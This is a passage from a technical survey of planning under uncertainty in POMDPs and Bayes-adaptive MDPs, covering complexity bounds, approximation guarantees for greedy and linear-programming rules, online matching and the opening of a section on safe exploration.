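A planner can therefore ignore the distant past. It keeps the last $t$ actions and observations, pretends that the belief was uniform $t$ steps ago, and updates that belief through the window. Dynamic programming over all possible windows then gives a policy. If $O$ is the number of possible observations, the planner finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward in time

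$$H\,(O|A|)^{\,C\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4}$$

for some constant $C$. This is quasi-polynomial when $\kappa$ is fixed. A simpler proof replaces $\kappa^4$ by $\kappa^2$ but adds a second logarithm to the exponent.

These bounds describe growth and don't help with an example this small. With $\kappa=\tfrac12$, the constants in the main proof give a window of about $2.4\times10^{14}$ steps, and those in the simpler proof give about 10 million, but the run lasts only 100 steps. The constants are probably much larger than necessary, but some dependence on $\kappa$ is unavoidable. If the state never changes and each observation identifies it correctly with probability $\tfrac12+g$, the effect of a wrong starting belief takes on the order of $1/g^2$ steps to fade.

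### Why quasi-polynomial time is necessary

Golowich and colleagues also prove that no planner can be much faster in general. In their construction, an agent must pass a long series of trials. Each trial draws a random clause from a formula, and the agent's actions set the variables in blocks. A single failure permanently rules out any reward. At each step, the sensor shows the complete state, including the clause, with probability $\kappa$, and otherwise shows a random state.

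With 200 variables and $\kappa=\tfrac12$, each action sets 10 variables and a trial takes 20 steps. In about one trial in a million, every reading is random, so the agent has to set the variables without any information about the clause. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the agent fails such a trial with probability at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, and the series contains enough trials that it fails at least one with probability at least 1/2. If some assignment does satisfy the formula, the agent is certain to succeed by using that assignment in every trial.

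In this construction, the size $N$ of the POMDP grows roughly as $e^{2\sqrt{\kappa n}}$, so $(\log N)^2/\kappa$ is of order $n$. A planner with running time $N^{o(\log N/\kappa)}$ could therefore decide satisfiability in time $2^{o(n)}$, even if its error were as large as 0.1. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no such planner exists. Informative observations reduce the time from exponential to quasi-polynomial, but not to polynomial.

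### Guessing the state

A weaker condition than observability is also enough for quasi-polynomial planning. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, consider a decoder, a rule that guesses the current state from the current observation alone. It may guess at random. The sensor is $\rho$-decodable if some decoder $D$ is right with probability at least $\rho$ in every state:

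$$\sum_o K(o\mid s)\,D(s\mid o)\ \ge\ \rho\qquad\text{for all }s.$$

For the noisy sensor with 10 states, the decoder can trust the reading. It is right with probability 0.55, because a random reading is also correct one time in ten. For the sensor with symbols A to D, each symbol fits two states, so the decoder can flip a coin between them and be right half the time. That sensor is therefore decodable with $\rho=\tfrac12$ although it is not observable. Conversely, Dobson and colleagues prove that a sensor with observability constant $\kappa$ is always decodable with $\rho=\kappa^2/9$. This formula can greatly underestimate $\rho$, giving 0.028 instead of 0.55 for the noisy sensor.

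Their planner relies on the following argument:

1. Add the decoder's guess to each observation. Mathematically, one can treat the result as if a hidden coin came up "reveal" with probability $\rho/2$ on each step. After a reveal, the guess is certainly correct. The agent never sees the coin.
2. The chance of no reveal in $L$ consecutive steps is $(1-\rho/2)^L$, which soon becomes negligible.
3. If the agent knew that the last reveal was $q$ steps ago, it could start from the guess made at that time and compute its present belief from the actions and observations since then.
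4. The agent does not know $q$, so it keeps a probability for each value below $L$. Its belief is the corresponding mixture of at most $L$ beliefs, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities on each step.
5. The planner rounds these probabilities to a finite grid and runs dynamic programming over every combination of a recent window and a grid point.

The window length is

$$L=\left\lceil\frac2\rho\,\ln\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil,$$

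or $H$ if that is smaller. The running time is a polynomial in the input size times

$$\Big(\frac{C_1\,|A|\,O\,|S|\,H}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

for some constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. In the 100-step example with $\rho=0.55$, the window has 39 steps. It can take about $10^{90}$ values, before counting the rounded probabilities, so the method is still far from practical. But the window grows slowly. For a run of 10,000 steps with the same relative error of 1%, it has only 56. The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues scales better when the run is long and everything else is fixed.

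The new argument works even if the agent never forgets old evidence, which can still affect the belief through the probabilities of the different values of $q$. In an example from Dobson and colleagues, the agent is in one of two groups of states and can never move between them, and each observation gives only slight evidence about which group it is in. The number of steps a wrong starting belief takes to fade is proportional to the number of states, so a short window alone would not be enough, but their decoder still works with a fixed $\rho$.

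A planner can also check decodability quickly. The best $\rho$ is the solution of a linear program, which has 101 variables for 10 states and 10 observations. Computing the best $\kappa$, however, is NP-hard, because it requires finding the two beliefs that the sensor separates worst, and Dobson and colleagues construct sensors for which this means finding the sparsest cut in a graph. The sparsest cut splits the vertices into two groups with the fewest edges between them relative to the groups' sizes.

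Every observable sensor with a fixed $\kappa$ is decodable with a fixed $\rho$, so the quasi-polynomial lower bound applies to decodable sensors as well.

### Applying the conditions to an unknown environment

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the hidden state is a pair $(i,s)$ of hypothesis and visible state, and the agent observes $s$. Observability always fails when there are at least two hypotheses, because an agent certain of $(1,s)$ and one certain of $(2,s)$ hold completely different beliefs but expect the same observation, $s$. The failure reflects a real feature of these problems, since an agent that waits for 1,000 steps in front of the two buttons sees nothing that can replace its prior.

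If the sensor also gave some evidence about the hypothesis at every step, observability could hold. An agent with a safe way to wait could then find out which hypothesis is true before touching either button.

Decodability holds for every Bayes-adaptive MDP. The decoder sees $s$ and picks one of the $m$ hypotheses uniformly at random, so it is right with probability $1/m$. No decoder can guarantee a higher probability for all $m$ pairs $(i,s)$, because the probabilities it assigns to them add up to at most 1. With $\rho=1/m$, the exponent in the running time is of order $m\log(H/\varepsilon)$. Planning therefore takes quasi-polynomial time for a fixed number of hypotheses, even with traps and random transitions, but the time grows exponentially with $m$. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can avoid growth faster than any polynomial, because the clause problem is NP-hard even to approximate.

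For a fixed number of hypotheses, the older polynomial-time approximation algorithm of Burago and colleagues gives a stronger result. It applies because exactly $m$ hidden states share each visible one. The algorithm requires each state to produce the same observation every time, so decodability is more useful when the sensor is also noisy. With two hypotheses and the state seen through the noisy sensor, a decoder can take the reading as the true state and guess the hypothesis, which gives $\rho=0.275$. The window in the 100-step example is then 78 steps long.

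### A grid over beliefs

When there are a few hypotheses and the states are visible, the simplest method is to round the belief over hypotheses to a grid. With two hypotheses, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1. Golowich and colleagues note that classical methods of this kind are efficient for two MDPs that differ only in their rewards.

The grid has to be fine because rounding errors accumulate. Suppose each observation moves the probability of hypothesis X from 0.50 to 0.51. If the planner rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.05 after every step, the probability returns to 0.50 each time, and the planner computes its plan as if the agent could never learn.

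If rounding changes a belief by at most $\eta$ in total, it changes the expected future reward by at most $\eta H/2$. The planner makes such an error on each of $H$ steps when it estimates values, and the agent makes it again when it follows the resulting policy. The total loss is therefore at most

$$H^2\eta .$$

In the 100-step example, allowing a loss of 1 lets us set $\eta=0.0001$. With two hypotheses, this takes 10,001 grid points for each state and step, or about 10 million values in total, which an ordinary computer can handle. The table compares the size of this grid with the window that decodability requires.

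| Hypotheses | Grid points per state and step | Window under decodability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,001 | 43 steps |
| 3 | 89 million | 64 steps |
| 5 | $1.4\times10^{16}$ | The whole run |
| 10 | $5\times10^{36}$ | The whole run |

For a fixed number of hypotheses $m$, the number of grid points grows roughly as $(H^2/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$, so the method takes polynomial time. But each further hypothesis multiplies the number of grid points by about $H^2/\varepsilon$. If the hypotheses are deterministic, the planner needs no grid, because the agent can reach at most $2^m-1$ beliefs, or 1,023 for 10 hypotheses.

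### When the agent can reach only a few kinds of belief

A grid over all beliefs may be wasteful, since an agent may never come near most of them. Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, measure the size of the set of reachable beliefs by its covering number, the smallest number of beliefs such that every reachable belief lies within $\delta$ of one of them.

They wanted to explain a practical success. In a test problem called Tag, a robot chases a target among 29 cells and sees the target only when both are in the same cell. The problem has 870 states, so a belief is a list of 870 probabilities. When it appeared, it was among the largest POMDPs anyone had tried to solve, but two years later an algorithm found an approximate solution in under a minute. The reachable beliefs still span at least 860 dimensions, so their dimension does not explain this. Their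 covering number does better. The robot always knows its own position, so each belief has at most about 30 non-zero entries, and the covering number is at most

$$30\cdot\Big(\frac{30}{\delta}\Big)^{30}.$$

This is still a very large number, but the exponent is 30 instead of 870.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a planner can approximate the best discounted value in time polynomial in the covering number. The planner searches the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, and when it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the earlier value. For a Bayes-adaptive MDP, their argument about visible variables bounds the covering number by $|S|(m/\delta)^m$. When $m=2$, one number describes the belief, so a direct count is lower. In that case, with 10 states, $\gamma=0.99$ and a normalised error of 0.01, the theorem requires $\delta\approx0.000025$.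 About 400,000 pairs of state and belief are then enough, and the search goes about 530 steps deep.

Other properties can also limit the number of reachable beliefs. If movement is noisy and the agent sees little, its belief about its position becomes smooth enough to describe with a few numbers. If moves have the same effect everywhere, as on a large open grid, their order does not affect the belief between observations. Both properties help when the agent's position is hidden, but neither simplifies uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, because the true hypothesis is fixed and moving does not smooth the agent's belief about it.

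Small coverage has to apply to all reachable beliefs, including those the agent would reach only through poor choices. Hsu and colleagues show that planning is NP-hard if only the optimal policy keeps to a small set of beliefs. In their proof, a searcher looks for a target hidden at one of $n$ places and collects a reward at the exit if its route passed the target. Moves between some pairs of places carry a small penalty, and all other moves carry twice that penalty. The best route is a single path, so it passes through only about $n$ beliefs, but finding it solves the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip can visit every vertex exactly once. Planning would take polynomial time given a list of beliefs covering that path, so the difficulty lies in finding those beliefs.

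Observability does not guarantee a small covering number either. Golowich and colleagues give an observable POMDP with so many different reachable beliefs that every cover has exponential size. Their window method still works because its approximate beliefs are close to the true ones on average, even though a few histories may lead to large errors.

### Short lifetimes

If the agent discounts heavily, a planner can cut off the tree of possible futures after a few steps, as in any discounted POMDP. With visible states, a tree of depth $T$ has $(|A||S|)^T$ branches, which is polynomial in $|A|$ and $|S|$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ and the allowed error are fixed. Extra hypotheses make each Bayesian update take longer but don't add branches.

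The table gives the size of this tree for 10 states and 2 actions.

| Discount factor | Value ignored after the last step | Depth | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At most 0.05 | 5 | 3.2 million |
| 0.9 | At most 0.05 | 29 | $5\times10^{37}$ |
| 0.99 | At most 0.01 | 459 | $10^{597}$ |

When there are many states, a planner can sample the tree instead of building all of it. Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced this method for large MDPs and called it sparse sampling. For each action, the planner draws a fixed number of possible next states, evaluates each in the same way, and averages the results. The accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples, not the number of states. A thousand samples of values between 0 and 1 give a standard error of at most 0.016. With a million states and two actions, a complete tree of depth 5 has about $3\times10^{31}$ branches, while a tree with a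 thousand samples per action has about $3\times10^{16}$. Arumugam and Singh report that Wang and colleagues adapted sparse sampling to Bayes-adaptive MDPs in 2005, and that later planners combined it with more selective forms of tree search.

An agent that repeats the search at every step may lose more than the error of a single estimate. Hsu and colleagues cite a bound of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that error, or twice the error at $\gamma=0.5$ and 198 times the error at $\gamma=0.99$. Longer lifetimes therefore require both a deeper tree and better estimates.

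Sampling makes the tree narrower but no shallower. The hardness proofs use lifetimes that grow with the number of variables, so the tree becomes exponentially large. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$, about 97% of the value comes from the first five steps. The method is then fast because the agent gives little weight to later decisions, even if they include traps that do permanent damage.

### When all the evidence arrives early

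An agent may need to learn during only a short part of a long run. Once it knows which hypothesis is true, it can follow the best policy for that MDP, which dynamic programming finds quickly. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the first time step by which the agent is certain of the true hypothesis, whatever policy it has followed and whatever it has seen. The information horizon is 1 if the agent knows the true hypothesis from the start, and 2 if every possible first action reveals it.

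The planner first solves all $m$ MDPs, then works backwards from the information horizon $I$, using those solutions as the values of the remaining steps. Before time $I$, there are at most $(|A||S|)^{I-1}$ histories. In the 100-step example with $I=4$, that is 8,000, compared with $10^{129}$ for the whole run. Solving the MDPs for 10 hypotheses adds roughly 200,000 arithmetic operations.

A short information horizon makes planning easy but does not protect the agent. If an agent has to press one of the two buttons on its first step, it learns the true hypothesis immediately, so $I=2$ and planning is trivial, but the agent still ends up in Hell half the time. Adding an action that only waits makes the information horizon infinite without making planning any harder. One policy that never learns anything, such as waiting forever, is enough to make the horizon infinite, even if no sensible agent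 would follow it.

Noisy evidence also makes the information horizon infinite, because it never removes all doubt. Arumugam and Singh therefore map every belief to the nearest member of a finite cover that includes complete certainty in each hypothesis. The planner then treats an almost certain hypothesis as certain, which can make the information horizon finite. They warn that a coarse cover may lead the agent to settle on the wrong hypothesis too early.

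If the cover is accurate to within $\delta$ in total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences, they prove that the resulting policy loses at most

$$4\delta\,(H-1)H^2$$

of total reward from the first step. For a loss of 1 over 100 steps, $\delta$ has to be about 0.00000025. With two hypotheses, the cover then needs about 2 million points for each state, roughly 200 times as many as the earlier grid, because this bound grows with the cube of the horizon instead of its square.

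## When does a simple rule earn a fixed share of the best value?

A planner that must handle every explicit prior can guarantee little more than $1/m$ of the Bayes-optimal value. In some narrower problems, a polynomial-time rule always earns a constant fraction of the best policy's value, even though there are exponentially many possible hidden facts and the agent makes choices it can never undo. These problems include placing sensors that may fail, running jobs of unknown length before a deadline, and assigning taxis to passengers who may not turn up.

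### Picks with diminishing returns

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) studies an agent that may pick $k$ items from a set $E$. Each item has a hidden state, which the agent sees only after picking the item. The prior is a joint distribution over all the states, and the reward $f$ depends on the picked items and their states. A pick is final because it uses up one of the $k$ chances, but it never changes a hidden state.

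Let $\psi$ stand for the picks and observations so far. The expected gain from picking item $e$ next is

$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{picks so far and }e)-f(\text{picks so far})\,\big|\,\psi\big].$$

The problem is adaptive monotone if this gain is never negative. It is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(e\mid\psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains everything in $\psi$ and perhaps more. In other words, an item never becomes more useful as the agent picks and learns more. The greedy rule picks the item with the largest expected gain, observes its state and repeats.

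Suppose an agent has two sensors to place in a six-room building. Site A covers rooms 1, 2, 4 and 5, site B covers rooms 1, 2 and 3, and site C covers rooms 4, 5 and 6. Each sensor works with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and the agent learns whether the first one works before it places the second. The reward is the number of rooms covered.

Site A has the largest expected gain, 3.2 rooms against 2.4 for B or C, so the greedy rule starts there. If the sensor at A works, B adds only room 3, for an expected gain of 0.8. If it fails, B still adds its full 2.4. The greedy rule therefore covers $3.2+0.8\times0.8+0.2\times2.4=4.32$ rooms on average. The best policy starts with B, then uses C if the first sensor works and A if it fails, which covers $2.4+0.8\times2.4+0.2\times3.2=4.96$ rooms on average. The greedy rule earns 87% of that value.

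To see why it can never do much worse, suppose the greedy rule has made $i$ picks, with expected reward $G_i$, and the agent then carries out the best $k$-pick policy from the beginning. Extra picks never reduce the expected reward, so the two together earn at least $V^*$. Each of the $k$ added picks gains at most what it would gain if the agent made it immediately, and the next greedy pick has the largest immediate gain. Therefore

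$$V^*-G_i\le k\,(G_{i+1}-G_i).$$

Every greedy pick closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, which gives

$$G_k\ \ge\ \Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1k\big)^k\Big)V^*\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)V^*\approx0.632\,V^*.$$

With two picks, the rule guarantees at least 0.75 of the best value, regardless of the number of hypotheses. If the prior is given as an explicit list, computing a gain takes one pass through it. Otherwise the agent can estimate gains by sampling, and picking an item whose gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the largest each time lowers the guaranteed value by at most $k\varepsilon$ in total.

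Diminishing returns also reduce computation. A gain the agent computed earlier remains an upper limit, so the agent can skip items whose old gain is already too small. In a test with 357 traffic sensors on a Californian highway, this cut the number of evaluations by a factor of 30 to 38. The sum of the $k$ largest gains is also an upper limit on what any policy can earn. In the six-room example, this sum is $3.2+2.4=5.6$ before the first pick, so the agent knows that 4.32 is at least 77% of the best value without finding the best policy.

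No fast algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1-1/e$ of the best value unless P equals NP. Golovin and Krause take this limit from a theorem by Uriel Feige, which applies even when the agent knows every state in advance.

Correlated states can break the condition. If the sensors share a power supply, so that either all of them work or none does, the expected gain from a sensor at B rises from 2.4 to 3 once the agent sees the sensor at C work. Stronger links between items can rule out any useful guarantee. Golovin and Krause construct treasure hunts in which the states of some items encode the treasure's location in a complicated way. The best policy always finds the treasure with few picks, but no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of $|E|^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best reward unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to $\Sigma_2^P$. A bad pick in these problems only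 uses up part of the budget.

### Jobs of unknown length

In the stochastic knapsack problem, which Dean, Goemans and Vondrák introduced, an agent has $B$ units of time and a collection of jobs. Each job's length is random with a known distribution, and the agent learns it only by finishing the job. The agent cannot stop a job it has started, and a job still running when time runs out yields no value.

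Dean and colleagues guaranteed a constant fraction of the best value for jobs whose reward does not depend on their length. They also showed that the problem is PSPACE-hard if reward and length may be correlated. *Approximation Algorithms for Correlated Knapsacks and Non-Martingale Bandits* (Gupta, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2011) proves that a fast algorithm can earn a constant fraction in the correlated case too.

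Their method starts from a linear program, in which one maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the probability that a policy starts job $i$ after $t$ units of the budget have gone. Let $S_i$ be the job's length, and $R_{i,t}$ its expected reward from such a start, counting only lengths that still fit. The program maximises $\sum_{i,t}R_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$ subject to

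$$\sum_t x_{i,t}\le1\ \text{ for every }i,\qquad \sum_i\sum_{t'\le t}x_{i,t'}\,\mathbb{E}[\min(S_i,t)]\le2t\ \text{ for every }t\ge1.$$

Every policy satisfies the second constraint. Of the jobs it starts by time $t$, all but the last have finished by then, so their lengths add up to at most $t$. The last one adds at most another $t$ if we cap its length at $t$. A policy has to start a job before it learns the length, so whether it starts the job is independent of the length, and the expected total is the left side of the constraint. The program is a relaxation, so its value is at least $V^*$, though its solution need not correspond to any real policy.

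Without the constraints on start times, the program could greatly overestimate the best value. Suppose there are 100 jobs and 100 time units. With probability 0.01, a job takes all 100 units and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise it takes one unit and gives no reward. Only the first job the agent runs has enough time to give a reward, so the best value is 0.01. A simpler program that uses only average lengths would fit in about 50 jobs of 1.99 units each and estimate the value at 0.50. In the program of Gupta and colleagues, the constraint for $t=1$ allows at most two jobs to start by that time, so the estimate is only 0.02.

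A rounding step turns the solution into a policy:

1. For each job, draw a planned start $t$ with probability $x_{i,t}/4$. Drop the job with the remaining probability, which is at least 3/4.
2. Go through the surviving jobs in the order of their planned starts.
3. Run a job if the earlier ones have used no more time than its planned start allows. Otherwise skip it.

Because the first step divides all the probabilities by 4, the other jobs use at most $t/2$ of the first $t$ time units on average. By Markov's inequality, they use all $t$ units with probability at most 1/2, so a job with planned start $t$ runs with probability at least 1/2. If it runs, it starts no later than planned and so earns at least $R_{i,t}$ on average. The policy earns at least $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$ of the program's value, and so at least $V^*/8$. It hardly adapts, since it fixes the order in advance and uses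 the observed lengths only to decide which jobs to skip.

If the agent may abandon a job partway through, the best value can rise by an arbitrarily large factor. For this setting, Gupta and colleagues use a coin flip to decide whether to collect only the rewards of jobs that turn out shorter than half the budget, or only those of longer ones. For short jobs, they use a second linear program that also determines when to abandon a job. For long jobs, abandoning is pointless because a job reveals nothing useful about its reward until half the budget has gone, and by then no other long job can finish. Each case guarantees at least 1/8 of the best value possible from its own rewards, so the coin flip guarantees at least 1/16 of the best overall value on average.

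### Arms that the agent may not resume

The knapsack problem is a special case of a bandit problem with known transition probabilities and a fixed number of pulls. Because the number of pulls is fixed, each pull of one arm leaves fewer for the others, so choosing the arm with the highest Gittins index is no longer always optimal.

Many such problems satisfy a martingale condition, which means that the expected reward of an arm's next state equals the reward of its present state. This is natural when an arm has a fixed but unknown success rate. If all rates are equally likely at first, the predicted chance of success is 1/2. It becomes 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure, which average 1/2. Gupta and colleagues report that under this condition, an agent can earn a constant fraction of the best value without ever returning to an arm it has left.

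The condition fails if an arm gives a reward only after several pulls, as when a customer buys only after repeated contacts. A near-optimal policy may then have to leave an arm and return to it later. Gupta and colleagues still obtain a constant fraction of the best value, again using a linear program with a variable for every state and time. They split its solution into random schedules, one per arm, that specify when to pull the arm and when to give up on it.

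The schedules may clash, and alternating between them can lose reward. For example, if an arm gives a reward only after $B$ pulls and the agent has exactly $B$ pulls, a single pull of another arm loses the whole reward. The algorithm therefore first reshapes the schedules so that most pulls come in unbroken stretches, and then finishes every stretch it begins.

### Taxis and passengers

*Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* (Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that assigns waiting taxis to passengers. The agent knows the order in which passengers may appear and the probability $p_t$ that passenger $t$ appears, independently of the others. When a passenger appears, the agent must immediately assign a free taxi or turn the passenger away. It earns $w_{i,t}$ if taxi $i$ takes passenger $t$, and each taxi serves only one passenger.

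Earlier arrivals carry no information about later ones, so the agent has nothing to learn. The problem is hard because the agent must decide which taxis to keep for later, and $n$ taxis can be free in $2^n$ combinations.

Much of the literature compares algorithms with a "prophet" who, much like the informed agent, sees all the arrivals in advance. Suppose there is one taxi. The first passenger is certain to appear and is worth 1, while the second appears with probability 0.01 and is worth 100. Without knowing whether the second will appear, the taxi earns 1 on average whichever passenger it chooses. The prophet earns $0.01\times100+0.99\times1=1.99$. The optimal policy is obvious here, so it earns only about half as much as the prophet purely for lack of information. *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (Braverman, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2024)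 therefore compares algorithms with a "philosopher", who cannot see the future but has unlimited time to compute, and so follows the Bayes-optimal policy.

Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that approximating the philosopher's value to within some constant factor below 1 is PSPACE-hard. They start from formulas in which an agent and a coin take turns setting variables. Early passengers force choices between taxis that represent the variables' values, and later passengers test the clauses by requesting particular taxis. The constant is very close to 1; the survey *Online Matching* (2024) puts it at "some 0.999". The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that earns nearly all of the philosopher's value.

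Known algorithms start from a linear program whose variable $x_{i,t}$ is the probability that taxi $i$ serves passenger $t$. The most important constraint is

$$x_{i,t}\ \le\ p_t\Big(1-\sum_{t'<t}x_{i,t'}\Big).$$

The right side is the probability that the passenger appears multiplied by the probability that the taxi is still free. These events are independent for any policy that cannot see the future, because it makes its earlier decisions about the taxi without knowing whether passenger $t$ will appear. A prophet can violate the constraint by keeping the taxi exactly when a valuable passenger is coming. With one taxi and two passengers, the program's value is 1, which is correct, but it would be 1.99 without the constraint.

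To turn the solution into a policy, Braverman and colleagues let each free taxi "propose" to an arriving passenger with a probability chosen to match the totals in the program's solution. The passenger gets the most valuable taxi that proposes. Because the taxis propose independently, a passenger sometimes gets no proposal. If $n$ taxis each propose with probability $1/n$, this happens with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 0.37 for large $n$. The policy earns $1-1/e$ of the philosopher's value.

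Pivotal sampling reduces the waste by coordinating the proposals. It takes two taxis at a time and shifts probability from one to the other at random until one of them is certain to propose or certain not to. Each taxi's overall probability of proposing stays the same, but in the example with $n$ taxis exactly one now proposes.

Some waste remains because the set of free taxis is random. Suppose the proposal probabilities of the free taxis add up to 0.6 in half of all runs and 1.4 in the other half. The passenger then gets a proposal with probability $\tfrac12(0.6+1)=0.8$, although the average total is 1. To limit this variation, the algorithm sometimes discards a taxi that proposed but was not chosen. With a further adjustment to the linear program's solution, it earns 0.678 of the philosopher's value. Papadimitriou and colleagues had achieved 0.51.

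*The Keychain Problem* (2025) still gives 0.678 as the best ratio for independent passengers. It proves a ratio of $1-1/e$ when ride values may be correlated in any way, with a running time that grows with the number of outcomes in the prior. An explicit prior is easier to handle here than in the clause problem because the agent's assignments don't affect what it observes. If the prior lists $m$ possible arrival sequences, there are at most $m$ histories at each step, whatever the agent does.

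The hardness proof of Papadimitriou and colleagues depends on choices coming before tests. Teng and Yang (2026), in *Computational Hardness of Online Stochastic Matching*, show that planning is hard even if every passenger comes from the same distribution, so no such order exists. They start from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two sides with as many edges as possible between them. Each vertex $u$ has two taxis, $u^+$ and $u^-$, and common passengers who accept either. Once one of the taxis has left, the remaining taxi determines which side $u$ is on.

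Each edge also has two rare kinds of passenger, one that accepts only the plus taxis of the edge's two vertices and one that accepts only their minus taxis. If the vertices are on different sides, a taxi is free for either kind, but if they are on the same side, the agent can serve only one kind. A good policy therefore has to find a large cut, and the maximum cut is NP-hard to approximate beyond some constant factor.

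Teng and Yang show that computing an optimal policy is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem when there is a single taxi and passengers drawn from different distributions arrive in random order. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms get as close to the optimum as desired, so the hardness applies only to closing the remaining gap.

An agent that can commit in small amounts has a better guarantee. *Philosopher and Prophet Inequalities for Divisible Items* (Oliveira, Singh and Singla, 2026) gives a rule for dividing resources such as computing time or bandwidth among buyers who arrive one by one and whose valuations show diminishing returns. Solving a relaxation of the problem yields a target share for each buyer and a predicted amount left at each point. The rule never gives a buyer more than the target, and it gives less when less is left than predicted. It earns at least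 2/3 of the best policy's value, although computing the exact optimum is intractable even for a single resource.

### An assistant that cannot do lasting harm

In Fern and Tadepalli's restricted model, an assistant suggests the user's next action without knowing the user's goal, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the user accepts. Each step happens only once, so the assistant can never recover a missed reward. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule loses very little reward.

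The rule keeps a list of goals that fit everything the user has done, and suggests the action that suits the goals with the largest total prior probability. It is myopic because it does not account for what the user's response will reveal. It also leaves out part of the evidence, since it does not reweight the remaining goals by how well they predict the user's earlier actions.

Each rejected suggestion cuts the total prior probability of the goals on the list by at least half. Suppose the assistant suggests action $a$ and the user takes $a^*$ instead. The only goals that remain are those that $a^*$ suits and $a$ does not. If the goals that $a$ suited held at least half of the probability, the rejection removes at least that half. If they held less than half, so did the goals that $a^*$ suited, because the assistant chose the action whose goals had the greater total probability. The remaining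 goals are all among those that $a^*$ suited, so they also hold less than half.

If the true goal is $g$, the list's probability never falls below $w_g$, so the user rejects at most $\log_2(1/w_g)$ suggestions. On average this is at most

$$\sum_g w_g\log_2\frac1{w_g},$$

the entropy of the prior. With 100 equally likely goals, the user rejects at most six suggestions, so the assistant earns at least 94 out of 100 in a run of 100 steps. In a run of 10 steps the guarantee is only 4 out of 10. An assistant that has the wrong prior can treat all $G$ goals as equally likely and still have at most $\log_2 G$ rejections.

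No policy can do much better than the myopic rule in general. Fern and Tadepalli describe a user who walks down a binary tree to one of $G$ equally likely leaves. With $G = 128$, the walk takes seven steps. Any assistant guesses wrong half the time, so it averages 3.5 rejections, compared with the myopic rule's limit of seven.

The guarantee assumes that the user is competent without help, recognises good suggestions and can ignore bad ones without losing value. Without the last assumption, a rule can make few mistakes and still earn only a small share of the best value. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals, each with its own first action, and a wrong suggestion ends the run. An assistant that stays silent for one step sees the user's action, learns the goal and earns 99 out of a possible 100. The myopic rule guesses immediately, has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and earns 1 on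 average.

### How far can one mistake spread?

Each of these guarantees compares a rule with a manageable upper limit on the Bayes-optimal value: the $k$ largest gains, the value of a linear program, or the reward of an assistant that knows the goal. The rule earns a good part of that limit because the total damage from separate choices is at most the sum of the damage from each. For example, one unlucky job can use the whole knapsack, but dropping most of the jobs keeps the combined risk to any remaining job at one half or less.

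In the graph problem, one choice can make many others harmful. In a star graph, where one central vertex is joined to the other $m-1$, each vertex has the same expected gain at first, $1/m$, so the greedy rule may choose the centre. Any further choice would then reduce the agent's chance of survival, which violates adaptive monotonicity. The greedy agent therefore stops and survives with probability $1/m$, while an agent that chooses every vertex except the centre survives with probability $(m-1)/m$.

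A linear program does not help either. The natural one has a variable between 0 and 1 for each vertex and requires the variables of any two neighbours to add up to at most 1. Setting every variable to 1/2 meets these constraints and gives an estimate of 1/2, but the true best value is $1/m$ when all the vertices are neighbours of one another. Extra constraints can correct the estimate for that graph. However, Zuckerman's theorem implies that, unless P equals NP, no upper limit computable in polynomial time is accurate to within a factor of $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ on every graph.

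The agent can again earn a constant fraction of the best value if each vertex has at most $d$ neighbours. It can choose vertices one at a time, always taking one with no chosen neighbour, until none are left. Each choice excludes at most $d$ other vertices, so the final set contains at least $m/(d+1)$ vertices, and the agent survives with probability at least $1/(d+1)$. When $d = 3$, that is at least a quarter of the best value, however many hypotheses there are.

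The chained clause problem violates diminishing returns because the first 17 wins add no reward and the 18th adds all of it. Suppose we instead give the agent 1/18 of the reward for each round it wins and let it continue after a loss. An agent that flips coins then earns 7/8 on average, and no policy can earn more than 1. The agent still cannot replay a lost round, but it now loses only 1/18 of the reward for that round instead of all of it.

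## Can an agent avoid traps without solving the full problem?

A fast planner can achieve a constant fraction of the Bayes-optimal value only in special kinds of problem. For general priors with traps, several researchers have therefore used other standards. Some require only that the agent avoid traps, and others compare it with a mentor (a person or program that can help it). An agent can meet some of these standards and still get much less value than the Bayes-optimal policy.

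### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only where it can probably get home again. A robot helicopter that is learning to fly, for example, should be able to land whenever its operator calls it back. The recall comes at a random time, and the agent then switches to a return policy. An exploring policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy satisfies

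$$\sum_i w_i\,\Pr\nolimits_i(\text{the agent gets home after the recall})\ \ge\ \delta .$$

Simpler definitions of safety do not work. Banning dangerous actions is too crude, because safety can depend on how often the agent takes them. If a bridge collapses with probability 0.1 on each crossing, one trip across and back is safe at level 0.8, but an agent that keeps crossing will eventually fall. Requiring a way back under every hypothesis is also not enough, because the agent may not know which way is the right one.

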